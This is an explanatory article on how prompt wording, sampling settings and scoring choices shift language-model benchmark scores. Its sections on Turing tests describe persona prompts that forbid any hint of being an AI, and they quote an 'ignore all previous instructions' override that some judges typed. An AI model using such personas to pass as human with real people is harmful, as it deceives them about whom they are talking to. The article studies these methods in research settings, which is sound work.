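# How prompts and sampling settings change the measured capability of language models

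## What goes into a language model's test score besides the model?

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. To find out what a model can do, developers and outside testers give it a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. The result is usually reported as one number next to the model's name. But whoever ran the test also chose the wording around each question, the settings that make the output more or less random, the version of the model and the marking rule. Other choices would have given a different score, sometimes a very different one. In Turing tests, where a judge has to tell a machine from a person in conversation, one model passed as human between 6% and 50% of the time, depending on the prompt.

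### How a model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the text so far to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns those scores into probabilities for the next token. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give an example with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words, where "all" has a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The software draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Because each step depends on all the text before it, one unlucky draw early on can change the rest of the answer.

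Asking a model a question therefore means supplying the beginning of a text, called the prompt. The prompt usually includes a system prompt, a passage that a product's developer puts before the user's text to set the model's task or role. Jurafsky and Martin give a minimal example, which tells the model that it is a helpful and knowledgeable assistant and should answer concisely and correctly. The system prompt for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 runs to 1,700 words. The model receives the system prompt and the question as a single string. Rewording either one leaves the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) unchanged, but it changes the input to each of those 300 steps.

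The settings act at the last moment, between the scores and the draw. The best known is temperature. If z_i is the model's score for token i and T is the temperature, the probability of drawing token i is

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Suppose there are only three candidate tokens, with scores 2, 1 and 0. At T = 1 the exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives the middle row below.

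| Temperature | Token with score 2 | Token with score 1 | Token with score 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

(Rounding makes some rows add up to slightly more than 1.) The tokens' ranking by probability is the same at every temperature, but less likely tokens are drawn more often at higher temperatures, and this adds up over a long answer. If ten steps in a row had these same probabilities, the chance of drawing the top token every time would be about 24% at T = 0.5 and under 2% at T = 1.

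Three other settings come up often. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. People call it temperature 0 because the formula approaches it as T shrinks towards zero. Top-p, as AWS's *Request and Response* page defines it, ranks the tokens from most to least probable and cuts the list off once their probabilities add up to p. With p = 0.9 and the T = 1 row above, only the first two tokens can be sampled. Reasoning effort controls how much reasoning a model writes before it answers. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* guide puts this at anywhere from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands, depending on the problem.

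On several recent models, effort is the main setting an evaluator can still control. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit temperature and top-p from their requests. The software developer Schmalbach (2026) reports on his blog, based on Google's developer guide, that Gemini 3.6 Flash and the smaller 3.5 Flash-Lite accept these values but ignore them. An evaluator cannot set the temperature of such a model and may not know what it is.

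### What a benchmark run consists of

The evaluator puts each test item (a question or problem) into a template, sends the result to the model, marks the output, and averages the marks. Jurafsky and Martin show a typical template for a computer science question from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark that covers many school and university subjects. It opens with a line announcing multiple-choice questions about high school computer science, then shows two questions with their answers filled in. The real question follows with its four options, and the template ends with the word "Answer:", so the model's next token should be a letter.

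The evaluator could have changed almost everything in that template, for example by showing five solved examples or none, or by asking for an explanation before the letter. The evaluator also chooses the marking rule. A rule that accepts only the bare letter will fail a model that writes out the right option as a sentence, and that failure is better evidence of how well the model follows the format than of how much computer science it knows.

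It helps to have one word for all of this. A configuration is everything that stays fixed in a test run apart from the items: the model version, the prompt, the sampling settings, the tools (a calculator, say, or web search) and the scoring rule. The score on a given benchmark is then a function

$$\text{score} = S(m, p, s)$$

where m is the exact model version, p the prompt, and s stands for the remaining settings, tools and scoring rule included. Published results often leave part of this out. Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, noted that the reports on LLaMA, PaLM, GPT-4 and Gemini, four of the best-known models of their day, did not disclose the instruction templates behind their scores.

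A setting left at its default is still part of s. Claude Opus 5.5 runs at medium reasoning effort by default and Claude Fable 5.2 at high, so someone who sends both models the same request without specifying effort tests them one level apart. Anthropic warns that such a request returns no error and that the change shows up only in cost, speed and results.

### One model, three scores

When the prompt varies but the model and settings stay fixed, a reader who asks how well the model does on the benchmark might want any of three numbers.

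One measure is the score on a fixed prompt, S(m, p₀, s), where p₀ is the prompt the evaluator used. Most benchmark tables list this score. It is the right number for a company whose product will send that exact prompt to that model.

Another is the average over a set P of reasonable prompts:

$$\text{average} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P} S(m, p, s)$$

A model's average score over reasonable prompts describes what users get when they phrase the task sensibly but without special care. To collect reasonable prompts, Mizrahi and colleagues had a model write a couple of hundred rewordings of each instruction, then had people remove the ones that no longer described the task. They counted the remaining prompts equally, although real users would use some more often than others.

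The last is the best score that any prompt in the set reaches:

$$\text{best} = \max_{p \in P} S(m, p, s)$$

Mizrahi and colleagues recommend the best score for developers who will build a model into one application and can try different prompts, and the average for companies presenting a new model. *Evalita-LLM* (2025), a set of Italian-language tests, now uses both measures, scoring each model on several prompts per task. The best score depends heavily on which prompts P contains. A prompt that includes the answer key would reach 100% on any test, so the best score means little until somebody specifies which prompts are allowed.

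A model's score with its best prompt can be far above its average score across prompts. On a rhyming task, Mizrahi and colleagues found that Falcon-Instruct-7b, a small open model from 2023, got 74% right with its best prompt and 17% on average. Such a small, old model is a poor guide to the size of the gap today, but the result shows that the choice of measure matters.

Made-up numbers make the arithmetic easier to follow. Let four reasonable prompts have true success rates of 20%, 30%, 35% and 50% for some model, where "true" means the rate over an unlimited supply of similar items. The average is 33.75% and the best is 50%. An evaluator with time for only one prompt, 100 items and average luck would report one of these lines:

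| Prompt used | Reported score | 95% interval | Contains the average (33.75%)? | Contains the best (50%)? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 20% | 12–28% | no | no |
| B | 30% | 21–39% | yes | no |
| C | 35% | 26–44% | yes | no |
| D | 50% | 40–60% | no | yes |

All four evaluators calculated their results correctly. The one who used prompt A may report that the model solves a fifth of such problems, and the one who used prompt D may report that it solves half. Neither can tell from their own data that the other result exists. If they take their intervals to describe the model regardless of prompt, they contradict each other.

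### Why more test items do not help

The intervals in the table come from the usual formula for sampling error, and it is worth being clear about what that formula covers. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions on a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger, unseen pool of questions. The score on the pool is what the evaluator wants; the score on the n questions in hand is an estimate of it. For items marked simply right or wrong, with observed score s̄, the standard error of that estimate is

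$$SE = \sqrt{\bar{s}(1-\bar{s})/n}$$

For prompt A, the standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 100), or 4 percentage points, so the 95% interval extends about 8 points in each direction. Miller attributes part of this uncertainty to which questions happened to be drawn and part to the model's own randomness, since a model that samples its tokens may get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Both parts shrink as the number of questions, n, grows.

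The choice of prompt appears nowhere in the formula, because the evaluator never varied it. To bring it in, imagine that the evaluator picks one of the four prompts at random and then tests it on n items. The variance of the reported score is now

$$\text{Var} = \text{Var}_p(S) + \frac{\text{E}_p[S(1-S)]}{n}$$

where the subscript p means "over the four prompts". The first term is the spread of the true rates themselves, and it has no n under it. With these numbers, 100 items give a reported score that typically lands 11.8 points away from the average. Raising the number of items to 10,000 brings that down to 10.8. A hundred times the work has bought one point, and it has also shrunk the printed error bar for prompt A from 4 points to 0.4, so that the report looks ten times as precise about the model and is hardly any closer to its average. Only trying other prompts reduces the first term.

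Miller's formula works for its intended purpose of estimating how the same configuration would do on more questions like these. It is a mistake to apply that estimate to other configurations.

### Capability and performance

The model failed 80 of 100 items under prompt A, which leaves open whether it could have done them. Psychologists and linguists distinguish competence, the underlying ability, from performance, what comes out on a particular occasion. The distinction goes back to Noam Chomsky in the 1960s. Performance can overstate or understate competence. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) gives the examples of a student who passes by cheating, without the knowledge, and one who has the knowledge but fails out of anxiety. The paper criticizes language model researchers for using the distinction almost exclusively to explain away successes.

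Failures can also be misleading. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a base model (one not yet trained to follow instructions) that fails a test because it cannot give its answer in the required format, although it may still assign a higher probability to the right answer than to a wrong one.

Not everyone accepts the distinction for machines. Nerves and limited memory can keep people from showing what they know, but it is less obvious what would do the same in a program. The linguist Roni Katzir, quoted in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023), holds that when language models fail "it is their competence that is at fault". This seems fair as a warning against assuming hidden competence behind every wrong answer, but the results from the four prompts are a problem for his view. The same weights produce 20% with one wording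 and 50% with another, and it is hard to see why only the first run should count as the measure of the model's competence.

Evaluators can use a more modest idea than Chomsky's notion of competence, without first settling what a model knows internally. Capability, in this sense, is what a model can do under at least one configuration in a stated range of allowed ones. Performance is what it did under the configuration used in the test. The result with prompt A describes the model's performance. Answering half the items correctly is within its capability because it can do so with prompt D, whether or not anyone has tried that prompt.

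Even the best of the four scores can understate capability in this sense. If the model solves partly different items under prompt A than under prompt D, then the share of items it can solve under at least one of the four prompts is higher than 50%. That share could be as high as 100%, and an evaluator needs the mark for each item, not just the four averages, to determine it.

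## How much does a persona prompt change how human a model seems?

The Turing test is based on a game that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A language model needs a prompt to play, because by default a chatbot will answer that it is an AI when a judge asks. Most experimenters have used a persona prompt, in which they tell the model to answer as a particular kind of person. Much of the evidence on the effects of these prompts comes from the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, who since 2023 have varied the prompt, model, temperature and judges.

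### A public game with 45 machine witnesses

Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, ran a two-party Turing test on a public website and recruited players through social media. In each game, a judge questioned one witness for up to five minutes and then decided whether it was a human or a machine. A witness's success rate is the share of its games in which the judge called it human. Each of the 45 machine witnesses combined a model (GPT-3.5 or the stronger GPT-4), a temperature between 0.2 and 1, and a prompt. All the prompts contained the rules of the game and a digest of recent news, but they differed in the opening passage, which set out a persona. For comparison, some judges questioned a human and others questioned ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows hand-written rules.

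Players completed 6,845 games. Jones and Bergen dropped 2,104 of them because the judge had met only machines in the last three games and might have concluded that nobody else was online. They dropped 11 more in which the judge knew the witness personally. In the remaining 4,730 games, people passed as human 66% of the time and ELIZA 22%. The language models did as follows (number of games in brackets, witnesses under the codenames that Jones and Bergen gave them):

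| Codename | GPT-4, all games | GPT-4, judges' first games only | GPT-3.5, all games |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| India | 6% (18) | 11% (9) | – |
| Victor | 17% (35) | 25% (16) | 5% (21) |
| AI21 | 21% (43) | 32% (22) | – |
| Juliet | 24% (68) | 31% (32) | 14% (21) |
| November | 31% (446) | 43% (87) | 20% (79) |
| Quebec | 35% (92) | 31% (36) | – |
| Sierra | 39% (90) | 38% (37) | – |
| Dragon | 50% (855) | 51% (709) | 14% (28) |

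GPT-4's 6% is a single success in 18 games, which fits a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 26%. Dragon's 49.7% comes from 855 games, which narrows its range to within 3 or 4 points, and the two ranges are still far apart. All of these witnesses had a persona, including the one at 6%, and three of the GPT-4 witnesses scored below ELIZA, so a persona prompt does little to guarantee that a model will seem human.

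Small edits to a prompt could have large and unpredictable effects. The Dragon prompt is a light revision of Sierra, which had the highest success rate, 41%, in the paper's first version. The revision told the model to be a little less informal, and the success rate rose. Similar edits to other prompts brought no such improvement. Jones and Bergen think it very likely that much better prompts exist and that their results understate GPT-4's ability.

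The gap between the two models also depends on the prompt. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 10 to 12 points with the Victor, Juliet and November prompts, but by 36 points with Dragon. Someone who tried only one prompt could have concluded that GPT-4 was a modest improvement or a dramatic one. GPT-3.5 with its best prompt (20%) did about as well as GPT-4 with one of its worst (17%).

### Temperature, spelling and who played whom

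A few of the GPT-4 witnesses differ from each other in only one way. Quebec and November, for example, use the same prompt at temperatures 0.5 and 1.

| Prompt | What varied | Success rates (games) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| tiktok_v2 (Dragon's) | temperature 0.7 or 1 | 30% (80), 50% (854) |
| sardonic_v1 | temperature 0.2, 0.5 or 1 | 29% (35), 35% (92), 31% (446) |
| sardonic_v2 | temperature 0.7 or 1 | 23% (146), 24% (90) |
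| tiktok_v1 (Sierra's) | some or many spelling errors | 12% (16), 39% (90) |
| tiktok_v2 (Dragon's) | few or some spelling errors | 35% (57), 50% (854) |
| sardonic_v2 | no or few spelling errors | 20% (90), 24% (90) |

Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1 was associated with a 20-point gain for Dragon's prompt and almost no gain for the second sardonic prompt. Jones and Bergen found no consistent effect of temperature. More spelling mistakes were associated with a higher success rate in all three comparisons, but a 4-point difference with 90 games in each group could easily be due to chance, and the 12% rate is based on two successes out of 16.

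All these comparisons would be more reliable if Jones and Bergen had assigned witnesses to judges at random. Instead, their software favored witnesses that were doing well. It kept a tally of each witness's wins and losses, weighted by how confident the judges were. Before each game, it turned every tally into a beta distribution, a curve showing which success rates are plausible for that witness. It then drew a random value from each curve and chose the witness with the highest one. A new witness has a wide curve, so it sometimes draws a high value and gets to play. A witness with many losses has a curve concentrated near zero, so it hardly ever plays again.

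This is a sensible way to find a good prompt quickly, but it measures the bad ones poorly. If two witnesses would each pass in 30% of games in the long run, each has a 17% chance (0.7⁵) of failing its first five. If one does and the other passes two of its first five, the second gets most of the later games and its rate settles near 30%, while the first stays at or near zero because it plays too seldom to recover. The lowest rates in the first table are therefore probably too low as well as imprecise, and the gap between the lowest and highest rates is probably too large.

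Jones and Bergen also released the witnesses in batches and improved the set-up as they went. The original system gave a witness no home city or list of languages, timestamped every message in UTC, and used a cruder formula for the typing delay. Later witnesses therefore had advantages that did not come from their prompts.

Dragon also faced less experienced judges than November. Judges got better at spotting machines as they played more games, and 709 of Dragon's 855 games were against first-time judges, compared with 87 of November's 446. Among first-time judges alone, Dragon's lead over November shrinks from 19 points to 8 (51% against 43%), which is within the margin of error. Dragon's 20-point lead over its twin at temperature 0.7 may also be partly due to a difference in the judges' experience.

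### One persona under random assignment

Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, retested the winning prompt under stricter conditions. They preregistered the experiment, recording their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting the data. They recruited 500 people through Prolific, a website that pays study participants, and randomly assigned each person to one role in one game. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 both ran at temperature 1 with a lightly updated version of Dragon's prompt. GPT-4 passed in 54% of its games (interval 44% to 63%), GPT-3.5 in 50%, ELIZA in 22% and people in 67%.

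GPT-4's rate held up, so Dragon's 49.7% was not just a lucky result selected by the search. But GPT-3.5's rate with Dragon's prompt rose from 14% in the public game to 50%, which reduced the gap between the two models from 36 points to 4, a difference not statistically distinguishable from zero. The judges, details of the prompt and probably the version of GPT-3.5 had all changed, so it is impossible to tell what caused the increase. Still, the 28 games in the public test were clearly a poor basis for comparing the two models.

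Both language models had the persona, so this experiment shows how well they did with it but not how much the persona contributed. Finding that out required running the same model without it.

### With and without the persona

Jones and Bergen (2026) used Turing's original design in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, posted as a preprint in 2025 and published in *PNAS* in May 2026. In this design, a judge chats with a person and a machine side by side and tries to pick the human. The machine's win rate is the share of games in which the judge picks it instead of the person. If judges cannot tell the two apart, the win rate is about 50%. A win rate reliably above 50% means that judges find the machine more convincing than the person.

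Win rates from the three-party game aren't comparable to success rates from the two-party game, because a lenient judge can call every witness human in the two-party game but must reject one in the three-party game. GPT-4o had a 77% success rate with a persona in an earlier two-party test and a 21% win rate without one in the three-party test. The difference comes from both the persona and the change of game, in unknown proportions.

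The researchers chose the models and the persona in a pilot with five prompts and seven models. Then they ran 1,023 new games, so good luck in the pilot could not inflate the final rates. The judges were 126 psychology students at UC San Diego and 158 Prolific workers. The version without a persona still had a prompt. It told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and that its goal was to convince the judge that it was human, and it supplied the rules, notes on the interface and recent news. These are the win rates:

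| Witness | Students | Prolific workers | Both groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, no persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The persona added 37 points for GPT-4.5 and 18 for LLaMa, an open model from Meta. Each difference has a margin of error of roughly 10 points either way, or a little more, because the usual formula treats the games as independent and each judge played several. The two models were level without the persona, but GPT-4.5 was 17 points ahead with it. An evaluator who compared them only on the plain prompt would have reported that neither model is better at seeming human.

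The 37-point difference is between a persona that had won a pilot and a deliberately bare instruction, so it is not a measure of what persona prompts do in general. With one persona in the public game, GPT-4 scored 6%.

For LLaMa, the choice of judges mattered about as much as the persona. Students picked it as the human in 45% of games when it had the persona, and Prolific workers picked it in 47% when it did not. Wording probably doesn't explain the difference between the groups. According to *The Transformer Revolution, Part 1* (2026), the two groups' persona texts differed only in the name of the recruitment site, although the background notes also differed (a class schedule for the students, the rate of pay for the Prolific workers). Jones and Bergen suggest that the students could draw on knowledge they shared with other students, such as the latest slang or where to get lunch on campus.

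The finding that these models fail without the persona also depends on the students. When Prolific workers chose between a person and a model without the persona, their choices did not differ significantly from guessing for either GPT-4.5 or LLaMa. But they played only 76 and 70 of these games, respectively, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

### Longer games and GPT-5

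Jones and Bergen ran a further study with 15-minute conversations because five minutes is short. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the researchers gave the persona to GPT-5 instead. GPT-5 won 59% of its 150 games, LLaMa won 56% of 151 and ELIZA won 17% of 95.

The drop from 73% to 59% does not mean that GPT-5 is worse at this than GPT-4.5. The 73% pools students and Prolific workers, while the longer study used only Prolific workers, so GPT-4.5's 76% with Prolific workers is a fairer comparison. Judges in the longer study also could not end a game early, and they exchanged nearly three times as many messages. The two witnesses used in both studies did worse in the longer games. With Prolific workers, LLaMa fell from 65% to 56% and ELIZA from 27% to 17%. If GPT-4.5 would have lost a similar 9 or 10 points, the change of model would account for only 6 or 7, too small a difference to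 distinguish from chance with about 150 games each.

The longer study shows that the persona still works over 15 minutes. It did not test GPT-5 without the persona, so it does not show how much difference the persona made.

### What the persona tells the model to do

The character in the three-party test is a 19-year-old who likes internet culture and video games, is a bit nerdy and introverted, uses slang and does not try very hard to convince anyone that they are human. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) reproduces the full prompt, which also requires most messages to be under 30 characters and forbids any hint that the witness is an AI.

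Dragon's persona is similar. It types in lower case with little punctuation, misspells words because it is in a hurry, is bad at maths, speaks only the languages on its list, and happily admits that it doesn't know things. The prompt also bans certain dated slang and warns against overdoing slang and misspellings, especially at the start of a conversation.

Most of these lines address something that gives machines away. In the public game, Jones and Bergen found that judges relied mainly on linguistic style (35% of their reasons) and on social and emotional traits (27%). Judges caught machines for being too formal, wordy or correct, and for being bland, overly polite or too eager to convince. Some judges caught them for forced slang, which explains the prompt's limits on slang. Jones and Bergen revised the prompt as they read the transcripts and verdicts.

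The professed ignorance matters because a language model's broad knowledge is a clue that it is not human. In the three-party games, judges who picked a witness as human because it did not know something tended to be right.

Small talk came up in 61% of those games, and a persona is well suited to small talk. Judges did best when they typed nonsense or tried a line like "ignore all previous instructions", but few tried this, and those who did may have been better judges anyway.

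Models given a persona could still be told apart from people. Hasan, Zhao and Hoque (2026), in *HAL*, had GPT-5 rate the witnesses in Jones and Bergen's three-party transcripts on 32 traits, then fitted a formula to predict from the ratings whether a witness was human. Brief, casual replies counted most towards "human", followed by typos and uneven punctuation, and lower-case typing also counted. Slang, playful humor and niche cultural references counted slightly towards "machine", which may mean that witnesses with the persona used more of them than real people do. The formula was right about 77% of the time on conversations not used to fit it. Human judges picked the right witness in only 55% of the same games, even though they saw the person and the machine side by side, so most of them evidently missed clues in the conversations.

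León-Domínguez, Flores-Flores and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Driven Agents with Prompts Designed for High Agreeableness*, translated Sierra's prompt into Spanish, gave the character a background in Monterrey, Mexico, and made three versions that differed mostly in how agreeable the character was. They had 102 university students chat with GPT-4o in all three roles. The students took every version for human more than half the time and the agreeable one more than 60% of the time. The experiment had no human witnesses for comparison, so we can't tell whether the personas were convincing or the students were inclined to say "human" to anyone.

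### Who earned the pass

GPT-4.5 passes the Turing test with a persona that Jones and Bergen wrote, but fails without it when the judges are students. Some researchers doubt that the model should get credit for the pass. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, argue that whoever writes a persona adds their own knowledge of the culture, the situation and how language models behave. The prompt then contributes to the performance, so it is hard to say how much of the result is due to the model.

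Jones and Bergen reply that every AI system needs instructions from somebody. They argue that a model with no prompt would fail simply because it would admit to being an AI, and that ELIZA also runs on rules a person wrote. But the comparison with ELIZA seems to weaken their argument, because Joseph Weizenbaum wrote the patterns from which ELIZA builds its replies, and it is natural to credit him if ELIZA fools someone. In GPT-4.5's favor, the persona prompt contains none of its lines, and the model improvised answers in 254 games to questions that the prompt's writer could not foresee.

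Jones and Bergen also argue that simple stylistic tricks cannot fully explain the model's performance, since in the three-party game the machine has to seem more human than a real person. This is a fair objection to the idea that a few typos are enough. But the real person had no coaching, and Jones and Bergen acknowledge that people might have done as well as the model if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

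Their other reply is that a developer could train the same behavior into the model, making an explicit prompt unnecessary, and that this would not change the conclusion. The study by Hasan and colleagues partly supports this. They trained seven open models of different sizes to prefer replies that scored as human on their formula, and people who chatted with two models side by side more often judged a trained model more human-like. Both models in each comparison had a persona prompt, so the experiment shows that training can add to a persona's effect. It doesn't show that training can replace the prompt, and even if it could, someone would still have chosen what to train for.

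Jones and Bergen concede that the prompt without the persona told the models what the game was and what they had to achieve, and that the models could not work out the rest. In *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, a UC San Diego press release on the study, Bergen says the models "have the ability to appear human-like" but may be less able to figure out what that takes.

LLaMa without the persona won 38% of its games and GPT-4.5 with it won 73%. This 35-point gain cannot be divided cleanly between the model and the persona, because the split depends on which is changed first. Changing the model first lowers the win rate by 2 points, to 36%, and adding the persona then raises it by 37. Adding the persona first raises the rate by 18 points, and changing the model then raises it by another 17. The model therefore accounts for either none of the gain or about half of it, and there is no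 reason to prefer one order to the other. The persona helps GPT-4.5 more than it helps LLaMa, and that extra gain comes from the combination of model and persona.

The experiment is good evidence that GPT-4.5 can pass for human in a five-minute chat when it has this persona. The students' 28% is strong evidence that it can't when simply asked to, and the Prolific workers' 42% at least doesn't show that it can. People who say "the model passed" and people who say "the prompt passed" often seem to be talking about different claims.

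Segersven and Henttonen tried to reduce the experimenter's role by having the model write its own persona. In May 2026 they told ChatGPT 5.2 that they were organizing a Turing test on language and culture and asked it for a prompt that would make a language model respond credibly. It suggested a Finnish student or working adult aged 18 to 35 who chats casually, leaves some sentences unfinished, forgets details, and avoids lists and balanced arguments. Jones and Bergen had arrived at a similar persona by trial and error. Thirty-six Finns then played a three-party game in Finnish. Their final verdicts were 17 right, 16 wrong and 3 undecided.

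The judges' favorite clue was colloquial Finnish, which they took as the sign of a human. They named it in 23 rounds of questions and were right in 2, wrong in 15 and undecided in 6.

If that result holds up, Bergen's remark about GPT-4.5 may no longer apply to newer models. But there were only 33 definite verdicts, so judges who are right 65% of the time could have produced a similar result. The software also told the model how long the human's answer was, which the model wouldn't know in an ordinary chat. And the researchers, not the model, decided to split the task into two requests, one for a character description and one for playing the character. The models without a persona in the three-party test got a single instruction to be convincing.

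At the other extreme, *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built to imitate one of the paper's authors, using ten years of that person's private messages. The judges, who were the author's friends and colleagues, picked the system over a human friend doing the same impersonation in 7 of 10 rounds, and picked the real author over the system in 13 of 20. Both results are compatible with guessing. The researchers supplied facts that no model could have learned in training, so a good part of any success is due to the material. A persona such as the 19-year-old gamer supplies hardly any facts, which is a reason to attribute more of its success to the model.

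Neither of these 2026 experiments included a second prompt for comparison, so they don't show whether models newer than GPT-4.5 still gain 37 points from a good persona or a plain request to seem human is now enough.

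## Do persona prompts make models more accurate?

The right persona raised GPT-4.5's win rate in the Turing test by 37 points. Prompting guides often recommend personas for ordinary questions too, such as writing "You are an expert in law" before a legal question. Accuracy is easier to check than human-likeness, because benchmarks have answer keys.

### An early test with 162 roles

In *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) tested 162 roles on 2,410 MMLU questions from 26 subjects. The roles were 112 occupations and 50 relationships, such as mother or friend. Some prompts assigned the role to the model ("You are a lawyer"), others assigned it to the audience ("You are talking to a lawyer"), and a control prompt contained only the question. They tested nine open models from four families and used six of them in the main comparison.

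None of the 162 roles did significantly better than the control. Most made no detectable difference, some lowered accuracy, and none detectably changed the accuracy of two Qwen models. Roles that matched the subject did better than roles that didn't, but only by about 0.4 percentage points. An effect that small is hard to detect in a single model, because the standard error on 2,410 questions is about 0.9 points at 70% accuracy. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against a large general benefit, but only weak evidence that there isn't a small one.

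Zheng and colleagues also scored each question with whichever of the 162 roles did best on it, and accuracy rose significantly. This is weak evidence of hidden ability, because a role could be right by chance, and even ten random guesses at a four-option question will include the right answer 94% of the time. A better test is to choose the role before seeing the answer. The researchers trained classifiers to predict the best role, matched roles to questions by similarity, and tried the role that had done best on other questions. Most of these methods barely beat picking a role at random, and for Qwen they did worse.

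The personas did change the models' behavior. In *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024) gave seven models 162 personas and, as a control, 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant". For every model and dataset, results varied more between personas than between paraphrases.

### Expert prompts in newer tests

Most later results range from a small loss to a small gain in accuracy. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open models on 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Depending on the model and the kind of expert, the persona helped or, often, made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of the tasks. Llama-3.1-70B improved on 37% of tasks when prompted as a fairly specialized expert, while Gemma-2-27b, prompted as a very narrow specialist, got worse on 22% and better on 11%.

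On MMLU, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found a clear loss. Accuracy was 71.6% without a persona, 68.0% with their shortest expert persona and 66.3% with a long one. Zhuang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Enhancement*, found something different when they gave six open models an expert persona in English, on MMLU and on MMLU-Redux, a corrected subset of it:

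| Model | MMLU, no persona | MMLU, expert | MMLU-Redux, no persona | MMLU-Redux, expert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.6% | 75.4% | 75.6% | 75.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.2% | 78.2% | 76.4% | 76.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 82.2% | 82.4% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 84.1% | 85.6% | 83.4% | 85.2% |
| Llama3-8B | 61.1% | 61.8% | 53.9% | 52.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 58.8% | 58.9% | 45.8% | 46.7% |

In the Qwen3 family, the accuracy gain from role-playing grows with model size and reaches 1.5 to 1.8 points in the largest model. Even in that model, role-playing hurt accuracy in 14 MMLU subjects while helping in 34. The language of the persona instruction could have a much larger effect. When it was in Khmer, Llama3-8B's score on MMLU-Redux fell from 53.9% to 24.9%, about what guessing among four options would give.

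The two studies disagree about the same benchmark, and model size doesn't explain the disagreement, because Zhuang's smallest models didn't lose 3 or 4 points either. Scoring may be part of the reason. Zhuang and colleagues counted whichever option the model assigned the highest probability, so a persona could not lower the score by making the model chatty.

Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona switches the model into following instructions and that this interferes with recall. *More Than Just Style* (2026) offers some evidence that the added text itself lowers accuracy. Prompts for two personality types lowered Llama 3B's score on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, by 3.7 and 5.7 points, while training the same personalities into the model lowered it by less than 1 point. Luz de Araujo and colleagues also found that irrelevant text can hurt, with a name or a favorite color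 for the model lowering its score by almost 30 points in the worst case. That is the largest drop across twelve names, six colors and many tasks, so chance probably exaggerates it, but their regression across all tasks also shows an average loss.

Giving a model a persona can lower its accuracy even when no persona text is added to the prompt. In *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave four small models personality traits by changing the activity of individual neurons. Accuracy on BBH, a set of multi-step reasoning problems, fell under all ten settings, including opposites such as high and low extraversion. Since every personality lowered accuracy, the loss probably came from interfering with the neurons.

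### Where the large gains come from

In *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Khan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) told 20 models to answer as an expert and think step by step. They compared this prompt with a plain prompt and with "Let's think step by step" alone on seven benchmarks. They report gains of up to 44 points, and the expert prompt beat the better of the other two in about two-thirds of cases.

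The 44-point gain is Gemma3-12b's rise from 23.2% to 67.3% on AQuA-RAT, a set of algebra problems with five answer options each. The starting score is suspicious because it is barely better than guessing, yet the same model solved 85% of the grade-school problems in GSM8K with the same kind of prompt. The scoring program takes the first token that looks like an answer, such as a capital letter from A to E, and marks the output wrong if it finds none. Gemma may well have solved many of the problems but written the answers in a form that the program misread.

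Khan and colleagues' test of unsuitable roles strengthens this suspicion. When told to act as a poet, Gemma2-9b scored 3.9% on AQuA-RAT, far below the 20% expected from guessing. Answers that the scoring program couldn't read could explain a score this low, since a model that knew no algebra could still guess.

The comparison also favors the expert prompt. For each open model, the published score on each benchmark is the best result from two roles in three positions, while each baseline had only one prompt. This selection also affects the finding about the word "expert". Replacing it with "amateur" lowered the score in all 18 combinations of model and benchmark, by 4.5% on average. But replacing it with "top" lowered the score in 16 of the 18, by 2.6% on average, and a top mathematician should know as much as an expert one. Much of the "amateur" effect probably comes from changing a prompt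 that had been chosen for its high score.

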